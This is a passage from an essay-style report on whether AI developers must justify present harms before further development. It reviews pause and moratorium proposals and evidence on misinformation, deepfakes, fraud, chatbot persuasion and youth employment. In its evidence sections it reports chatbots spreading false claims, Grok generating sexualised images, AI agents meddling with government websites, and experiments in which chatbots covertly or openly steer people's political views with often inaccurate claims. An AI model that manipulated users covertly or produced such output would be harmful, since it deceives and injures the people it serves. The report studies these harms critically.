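# Whether Present-Day Harms from Deployed AI Must Be Justified Before Further Development Proceeds

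## What is being demanded, and by whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell systems that write text, draw pictures, recognise faces and carry out tasks on a computer, and they are training more capable ones. Critics blame the systems already in use for misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance. Some critics argue that the companies must justify these harms, to the people who suffer them or to a public authority, before development continues. Others would let courts and regulators deal with harms as they arise, or think that a delay would do more harm than good. The dispute draws on moral theories of when one person may harm another, and on long-standing legal rules about when a dangerous activity may begin and when it must stop.

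The parties use several terms loosely, so this section defines them. A *present harm* is a harm that AI systems already in use are causing, as opposed to one that future systems might cause. *Further development* means training more capable models and building the data centres that supply the computing power. A model is the program a developer produces by running a learning procedure on very large amounts of data. *Wider deployment* means using existing models for more purposes, or making them available to more people, without training a new one. Deployment can expand without further development. If a government banned all new training, existing chatbots and face-recognition cameras would keep running and gaining customers.

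A *justification* consists of reasons showing that an act that harmed someone was still permissible. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* distinguishes justifications from excuses. A person who justifies an action denies that it was wrong, while a person who excuses it denies being responsible for it. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that a local councillor took bribes. The developer offers an excuse if it replies that nobody could have foreseen the error. It attempts a justification if it argues that a service this useful may fairly carry some risk of error, and that the councillor has no good complaint against the arrangement. An engineer's account of how the error happened is neither, and an apology is not a justification because it admits that the act was wrong.

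### Harming and wronging

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* defends the familiar view that an event harms a person when it makes things go worse for her than they otherwise would have gone. One of the account's well-known difficulties is that it can blur the line between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. For example, if a firm stops hiring trainees because a model does their work, it is unclear whether the firm has harmed the would-be applicants or only failed to help them.

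Another difficulty is preemption. Suppose a company releases an image generator and a stranger uses it to make a fake nude photograph of a woman. A rival would have released an equally good generator the following week, so she is hardly worse off than she would have been without the first company's release. Taken strictly, the account wrongly implies that the company did her little or no harm and that the rival did her none. One response is to ask what the industry as a whole has done to her, but this makes it harder to say who in particular owes her an answer.

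Even clear evidence that AI has harmed someone does not show that anyone has wronged them. A baker who opens a better shop across the road takes another baker's customers, and a judge who jails a burglar leaves him worse off. Neither has wronged anyone, because in each case there is a reason why the person who lost out has no valid complaint. Human rights law makes the same distinction. In a 2021 report on privacy and AI, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights accepted that a state may interfere with privacy if the law provides for it and the measure is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

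### The justification argument

The demand that justification come before development can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. AI systems in use are seriously harming people now.
2. Those who harm others owe them a justification.
3. Until they give it, they may not expand the activity that does the harm.
4. Further development expands that activity.

It follows that developers must not develop AI further until they have justified its present harms. We call this the justification argument. Campaigners tend to state only one or two of its premises, which is a reason to write them all down.

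The first premise depends on evidence, which differs from one harm to the next. The second, though intuitive, depends on who did the harm, and several parties may be involved. A man who makes a sexual deepfake has harmed its subject, but he used a tool that a company built and perhaps a website that another company ran. When police arrest the wrong person because of a face-recognition match, the police, the vendor and the developer of the underlying model can each blame the others.

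The third premise assumes more than it seems to, because someone can owe a justification without having to stop until they have given it. A factory whose neighbours sue it over a polluted river will often keep operating while the court hears the case, but the maker of a new medicine may not sell it before showing a regulator that it is safe. Both arrangements are familiar, so a defender of the premise has to explain why AI should be treated like the medicine rather than the factory.

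Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what "the activity" is. If it is running systems that spread falsehoods or misidentify faces, then training a new model doesn't expand it until somebody deploys that model. Until then, it expands through wider deployment of existing systems. If the activity is the AI business as a whole, further development does expand it, but then the third premise becomes hard to believe, because one vendor's faulty face-recognition software would bar a different company from training a model to design medicines. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody spends a fortune training a model without intending to use it. They have a stronger reply for harms that arise from making models rather than using them. If developers take artists' work without permission as training data, or if their data centres push up the neighbours' electricity bills, then more training means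 more of the same harm, even if the new models are never deployed.

Someone could accept all four premises and still think that development should go on, because the conclusion states a duty, and other considerations sometimes outweigh a duty. For example, a manufacturer may owe an answer to patients whom its last vaccine injured, but if an epidemic is spreading, many people may die if the next vaccine waits for that answer. Similarly, even if the argument is sound, the harm from delaying AI development could outweigh the duty.

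### Three strengths of the demand

People who say that AI companies must "answer for" their products may be asking for very different things. The mildest demand is that a company disclose what its system did, accept liability and compensate the people it hurt. Someone making this demand needs to believe only that AI is harming people and that those who harm others owe them a justification. A company could fully meet this demand while training its next model.

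A stronger demand is to fix or withdraw each harmful system. It applies the ban on expansion to one product at a time and usually bans continued use as well. It doesn't depend on the claim that further development makes anything worse. One version applies before a system exists. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) criticizes the European Union's AI law for assuming that a system will be built and then regulating how. It describes a toolkit that has the developers of a high-risk system justify the need for it. They identify the best existing practices, technical or not, and how well those perform. They accept that the people affected have a right to reject the system, and they get "exit doors" through which to abandon the project. Only then do they define what the system is for. The toolkit has them justify the need for one product, but not the harm that earlier products did.

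The strongest demand is that everyone halt further development until the harm has been justified. It is the only version that uses all four premises, and the only one that would require a company with a blameless record to stop because of what other companies' systems had done.

### Who has asked for what

In September 2021, the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, made the clearest early call to suspend AI because of harm it was already causing. Her office had found that people had lost social security benefits because of faulty AI tools and had been arrested because of flawed facial recognition. At the launch of the findings, her colleague Peggy Hicks said that "it's not about the risks in future, but the reality today", as UN News reported in *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021).

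Bachelet's recommendations were narrower than headlines about an AI moratorium suggested. The United Nations report urged states to ban applications that nobody could operate in line with human rights law, and to impose moratoriums on the "sale and use" of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards were in place. Before using remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd, authorities would have to demonstrate compliance with privacy and data protection standards and show that the technology had no significant problems of accuracy or discriminatory effect. This comes close to the third premise of the justification argument, since it forbids the activity until those responsible have made their case, but it applies only to selling and using particular systems. The report wanted oversight and human rights checks during development and did not ask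 anyone to stop training models, so its demand was to fix or withdraw those systems.

A demand to stop training came eighteen months later, on different grounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Its central principle was that developers should build powerful systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence "must be well justified". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond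 a reasonable doubt".

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter uses "justified" in a different sense from the justification argument. The signatories wanted good evidence for a prediction, while the justification argument requires reasons why an act that harmed someone was permissible. A developer might have excellent evidence that its next model will be safe and still be unable to justify the harm its last one caused. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also uses the word about a prediction. Its proposed global halt would end when humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause catastrophe. The 2023 letter does mention misinformation and lost jobs, but as questions about what "we" should let happen. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) states that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so those causing harm could have continued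 to do so.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to this within days. They had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", which the letter itself cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, listed three sets of harms that they said were already under way:

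- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft";
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information;
- the concentration of power in a few hands.

They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media and disclose their training data and model designs. They wrote that the companies that build and deploy AI tools should be responsible for making them safe, and that the people most affected, including gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, should have a say.

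They proposed regulation, not a halt, though one could read a wish to stop into their denial that the race to build larger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". The regulation was mostly for account and repair, with a duty of safety added. They were also a little unfair to the letter when they said it addressed none of the ongoing harms. It had called for liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarking to identify synthetic media, and they acknowledged agreeing with the watermarking.

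In 2023, people who spoke of present harm asked for accountability, while people who spoke of future catastrophe asked for a halt. That division largely held in September 2026. By then the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had appeared in July, and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic was calling for development to be paced. Lawmakers responded by asking for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future did not join the calls for a pause, but asked for strict regulation that "holds AI companies accountable for the harm they've already done" and prevents future harm.

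Speaking in Washington that month, Senator Bernie Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) quotes his forecast that AI "has the potential to eliminate tens of millions of jobs". Steve Bannon, once a strategist in Trump's White House, spoke at the same event and called for executive action to slow AI down. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

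Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, changed both his demand and his reason for it during 2026. In June his campaign published a platform on company governance, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026). The charters of leading AI companies would have to rule out profit at the expense of public safety, civil rights or democratic integrity, and the public would fill most of the board seats. By September he was backing a pause in development, citing the possible "demise of humanity", in the words of Common Dreams' headline of 10 September 2026. His October plan, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026), would freeze the training and release of the most powerful systems until independent scientists certified that they were safe. It opens with security breaches that had already happened, including AI agents that meddled with US government websites. He cited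 them mainly as signs of worse to come, and did not say what anyone owed to the people affected.

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, an American bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, comes closer to the full argument than any of these. It would stop the construction and expansion of data centres, and so limit the supply of computing on which further development depends. Ocasio-Cortez defended it by pointing to things that had already happened: immigration authorities using AI companies to surveil Americans, social media users making sexual deepfakes of women and children, and data centres raising electricity bills. "All of this harm", she said, had occurred because there was no federal law to regulate AI.

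The bill's sponsors cited long-term risks as well as present harm. The March announcement from the Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), described the aim as stopping products that threaten working families, privacy, civil rights "and the future of humanity". The June announcement from the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), gave almost the same list but ended it with "long-term economic and social stability".

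Even so, the bill does not require a justification. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, only a new law that was meant to put safeguards in place and expressly ended the moratorium could lift it. Congress could pass that law without any company having answered to a deepfake victim for what its product did. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

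### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In criticizing the 2023 letter, Gebru and her co-authors also argued that it was dangerous "to distract ourselves" with an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse while real harms went on. If they are right, the people asking for a halt because of future risk are hindering those asking for redress now, and an alliance between them would be a mistake.

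*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm into premises: such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer the public towards future risks, and draws legislators towards them too. Swoboda and colleagues found no support for the claim that this talk drives investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the growth in worry. Extra money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Their reasoning is good, though it mostly shows that the critics have not proved their case. Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

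*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides experimental evidence on part of the question. It reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from an online panel, balanced for gender and ideology. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much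 they would matter.

As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February study and by 0.25 in the June study. They also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. In the larger June study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Participants in every group in that study thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate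 harms more likely.

Reading about existential risk does not seem to make people care less about deepfakes. But the experiments measured individuals' views after they saw a few headlines, while the 2023 reply also concerned the letter's favourable press, the computing professionals who had signed it, and what regulation should focus on. A person can worry about both present and future harms more easily than a legislature can find time for bills on both. The experiments are therefore little evidence on whether existential warnings divert press and legislative attention from present harms, and the record on that is mixed. The Future of Life Institute itself joined the youth group Encode Justice in an October 2023 letter on both present harms and emerging threats, and the data centre bill also covers both.

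Some evidence suggests that influence runs the other way, and that people who fear catastrophe need to raise present harms to get a hearing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued from research on public opinion that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, whereas concern rose when messages focused on jobs, relationships and mental health. The first half of that finding is now somewhat dated, because many politicians were talking about the end of humanity by the autumn of 2026.

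The philosopher Seth Lazar rejected the distraction charge in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He called the idea that attention is a zero-sum resource "wrong on every level". Whether arguing for one cause takes support from another or adds to it depends on political skill, among other things, and nobody can settle that by reasoning alone. Future harms might also be morally worse than present ones, and people can't find out whether they are without looking ahead.

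Lazar defends a practice he calls anticipatory ethics, which means working out a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. He thinks it is especially apt when progress is rapid, discoveries reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which outcome occurs. In his view, AI meets all four conditions. He admits that the second is contentious, but argues that a software update can bring a new model to billions of people. He asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions, without claiming to foresee how things will turn out overall. He calls the range of cases that can be reasoned about in this way the "technological horizon".

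To show that the practice can work, he points to discrimination by algorithms that help make decisions about people. He says the damage so far has been smaller than the research literature gave reason to fear, because researchers exposed the biases early, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. This is plausible, but he gives no estimate of the harm avoided, and critics of those systems might say that much of the damage went uncounted.

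If Lazar is right, the justification argument is incomplete because it starts only from the harm that deployed systems are doing now. A model that reaches billions of people in an update can do damage before anyone has gathered the evidence that the first premise requires, and Lazar would want its developers to have thought about that damage while they could still change the design. Under the justification argument, if deployed systems turned out to be doing little damage, developers would have nothing to justify, whatever they were about to build.

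## How much harm has AI misinformation done?

The first premise of the justification argument is that AI systems in use are seriously harming people now. Misinformation is a common example, but the word covers at least four different things. A chatbot gives someone a wrong answer by mistake. A propagandist fakes a video of a politician. A fraudster clones a woman's voice to get money out of her parents. A schoolboy makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, which is hardly misinformation, since it can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

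Studies of AI misinformation measure different stages. Some count the false or fake items that AI systems produce. Others measure how many people see the items, whether those people believe them, or what damage follows. A large number at one stage is weak evidence of a large number at the next. A count of fake items can overstate the harm, because videos that nobody watches do none, or understate it, because one convincing phone call can empty a bank account.

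### Wrong answers from chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of what chatbots tell people about the news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers, in 14 languages, on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added judgements that its source never made.

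The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. The 45% covers more than false answers, since an answer could fail on sourcing because it cited nothing, even if everything in it was true. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and Gemini accounted for many of them. 72% of its answers had one, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two assistants. Other failures were worse. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a lewd joke from one of the station's satirical programmes as if it were reporting.

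Answers about disputed and fast-moving stories were the most likely to have problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

The test was a little artificial, because few people ask a chatbot to rely on a particular broadcaster. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers for an audience. The test measured only the chatbots' output, and nobody checked whether any user had believed a wrong answer or acted on one.

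The EBU and BBC do not seem to have repeated the test in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. The closest thing to a repeat is the 2025 study's comparison with an earlier test the BBC ran on its own. Between the two rounds, the share of AI answers in the BBC's tests with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

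Other organisations ran tests in 2026, but they used different questions and marking schemes, so their results don't extend that trend. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported more favourable results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked their answers to 22 questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive civic subjects, though some gave out-of-date rules or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

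Chatbots also make more mistakes because they now answer nearly everything. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, as The Decoder reported. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. This implies the share of claims they debunked also rose, from 51% to about 65%.

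Whether a wrong answer leaves someone worse off depends on what they would have read otherwise. In July 2026, the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard compared AI answers with ordinary search results, as NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes. They turned each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies into one neutral question and one leading question, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search links did. The AI summaries that now appear above search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the links did.

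On the counterfactual account of harm, then, someone who switches from search links to a chatbot may be better informed on average despite the errors, while someone who reads only the summaries may be worse informed. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets. But NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-linked sites about as often as search links did.

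Exposure to AI misinformation is growing from a low base. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, but only 1% called AI their main source. Most of the evidence of harm consists of single cases and near misses. In *Can you trust AI?*, Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which? reports asking ChatGPT how to invest his annual ISA allowance, which he gave as £25,000. British savers could put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led him to break the tax rules, and nobody knows how many savers have followed such advice.

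### Fraud and sexual images

Individual cases of fraud are easier to establish because there is a victim and a missing sum of money. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The total losses from AI fraud are much less certain. Fraudsters impersonated relatives and bosses long before AI, and victims often can't tell whether they heard a cloned voice or a human imitation. Figures for impersonation fraud therefore don't show how much of the damage AI added.

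A sexual image made without consent does harm whether or not anyone believes it is real. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate counts images produced, and the group could not tell from the sample how many of the adults had consented.

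UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL estimated from surveys in 11 countries that pictures of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Children may be wrong about how a picture was made, but the harm would be large even if the true number were much lower. Of the four kinds of harm, this one most strongly supports the first premise.

### Political fakes and political persuasion

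Faked political material is easy to find. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. When NPR asked Meta's chatbot about the story, it attributed the story to the magazine and mentioned doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph. But AI may add less to such campaigns than people feared. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections. They judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the makers of the rest could have produced much the same content cheaply without AI.

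A newer worry is that chatbots could talk people into political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test what makes a chatbot persuasive. The experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

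A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the adjustment a developer makes after a model has learned from its bulk data, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen replies would persuade a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o.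 Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

The persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, which tended to become less accurate as their number grew. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. They estimated that a chatbot combining everything that raised persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

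The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to make up information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims, so someone could leave such a conversation with false beliefs as well as a new opinion.

Short conversations with chatbots can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, so experiments on opinion may predict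 behaviour poorly.

### Have the fears outrun the evidence?

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a machine. Sceptics doubt that many people would do so unpaid, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide their best evidence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

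The stealthy chatbot had few openings to bring up a basic income. With three of the eight weeks left, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more openings, but 40% of the people in the stealth group still never encountered the subject. Eight weeks of stealth shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a basic income, the stealthy chatbot would have moved about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

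This is a strong reason not to treat the survey experiments as forecasts. But it comes from only one experiment, on a subject few people care much about, with a chatbot that had to hide its purpose. The experiment doesn't cover faked videos, or a party whose supporters choose to talk to its chatbot and then sign things.

Those who still worry can reply that fakes and errors may do their damage by making people doubt true reports, rather than by changing votes. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that only 37% trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since measurement began in 2015. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

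But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and politics, social media and the failings of news organisations could also explain the decline. Chatbots and fakes spread through whole countries at about the same time, which leaves no unexposed population for comparison. The reply is a good reason not to call the harm imaginary, but it gives no estimate of how large the harm is or how much AI contributed.

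### Three chemicals

The difficulty of measuring trust is part of a more general attribution problem. A harm can be real even when nobody can identify who suffered it or show that it happened. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrated this in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) with three imaginary chemicals, each of which reaches 1,000 people and causes cancer in five of them.

- One causes a rare liver cancer in 0.5% of those exposed. Almost nobody else gets this cancer, so all five patients know what made them ill.
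- Another raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. There are now about 15 patients. Ten would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can tell which ten.
- The last raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. There are about 105 patients where there would have been 100, and a difference that small disappears among chance variations.

Hansson thought that statistics would clearly reveal the extra leukaemia. This is optimistic with only 1,000 people, because an unexposed group of that size would have 15 or more leukaemia cases about one time in twelve, and 105 or more lung cancers about one time in three. Among 100,000 people, the chemical would cause 500 extra lung cancers, which would stand out if investigators knew the normal rate precisely.

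A sexual deepfake can be traced to AI because the picture itself is the evidence, though the woman it depicts may never find out that it exists. Fraud by cloned voice is harder to trace. Suppose cloning raises the number of successful impersonation frauds in a city from 1,000 a year to 1,500. All 1,500 victims know that they have lost money, and a third of them lost it because of AI, but without recordings of the calls nobody can tell which third.

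The harms from chatbots' wrong answers fall along the whole scale. A councillor whom a chatbot falsely accuses of taking bribes is an identifiable person with a specific complaint. Savers who pay too much into an ISA on a chatbot's advice are more like the leukaemia patients, because savers also made that mistake before chatbots existed. If the public is slowly becoming worse informed, that harm is like the lung cancer.

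Like the lung cancer, the effects of AI on political persuasion and trust are hard to detect. Even with a control group and 2,566 people in the final comparison, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish the one-point shift in votes from zero. Their 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. If a company steered all its users the same way, a one-point shift could decide a close election without anyone being able to detect it in the results.

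### Owing reasons to people nobody can identify

The second premise of the justification argument is that those who harm others owe them a justification. The woman in a deepfake can ask for one. In the leukaemia case, the manufacturer could write to each of the 15 patients and admit a one-in-three chance that it had made her ill. A lung cancer patient has about a one-in-21 chance of being one of the five people harmed, and she has no evidence that would prompt her to ask for a justification.

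Hansson's view of risk suggests a way around this problem, which is to treat everyone exposed as owed a justification, whether or not they fall ill. He argues that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. Conventional risk analysis compares total benefits with total risks, whereas Hansson asks for "sufficient reasons for accepting that Ms Smith is exposed to the risk". Someone could give those reasons to all 1,000 people before anyone fell ill, and none of them would have to prove she was a victim.

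On this view, a company that sells voice cloning owes reasons to everyone whose parents might get a call from a cloned voice, including people who have never heard of the company. The company might say that the same software lets patients who have lost their voices speak again. Hansson would not accept this reason if Ms Smith gained nothing herself, because he would normally let others expose her to a risk only when it was in her interest. Applied strictly, this severe standard would make it hard to justify even driving past a pedestrian, unless the pedestrian also gains from living in a place with cars.

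If the duty applies to risk, defenders of the justification argument need evidence that the risk is serious, but they no longer have to find victims. Hansson wanted precaution to begin with sound scientific signs of danger, even if these fell short of proof. He said that, as a rule of thumb, studies of disease can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more. For a common disease, they could miss a chemical that kills one in every 100 people exposed, even though proposed limits for tolerable risks of death are usually between one in 100,000 and one in a million. By the same reasoning, the lack of a measured effect on elections is weak evidence that persuasive chatbots are safe.

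Hansson suggested that in such cases researchers study how a harm comes about, as toxicologists do, instead of waiting for it to appear in the death rate. The persuasion experiments do something similar. Their results so far suggest that the risk is considerable when people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot built to persuade them, and small when the chatbot has to raise the subject without being noticed.

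## Is AI displacing workers, and are they wronged?

A worker who loses her job often does not know why. A graduate who cannot find a job may not know that a chatbot now does work she would once have been hired to do. Economists studying AI's effect on employment face the same attribution problem as Hansson's doctors, and they disagree about their findings even when they have unusually good records. The two most informative studies come from the United States and Denmark.

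### Fewer jobs for young Americans

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

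Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs has fallen by about 11% since 2022, while in the other three it has grown by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, a shortfall that was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the records show no general loss of jobs to AI.

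Firms reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. Base pay barely changed.

The best sign that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, and this association weakened steadily with age. In occupations where Claude mostly helped, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

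### Interest rates and over-hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either could explain why a young programmer struggled to find work in 2023.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. The occupations that suffer most from high interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When the researchers adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers went from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. Their measure of that sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rate increases affected software companies. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the result, and leaving out technology firms reduced it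 only slightly.

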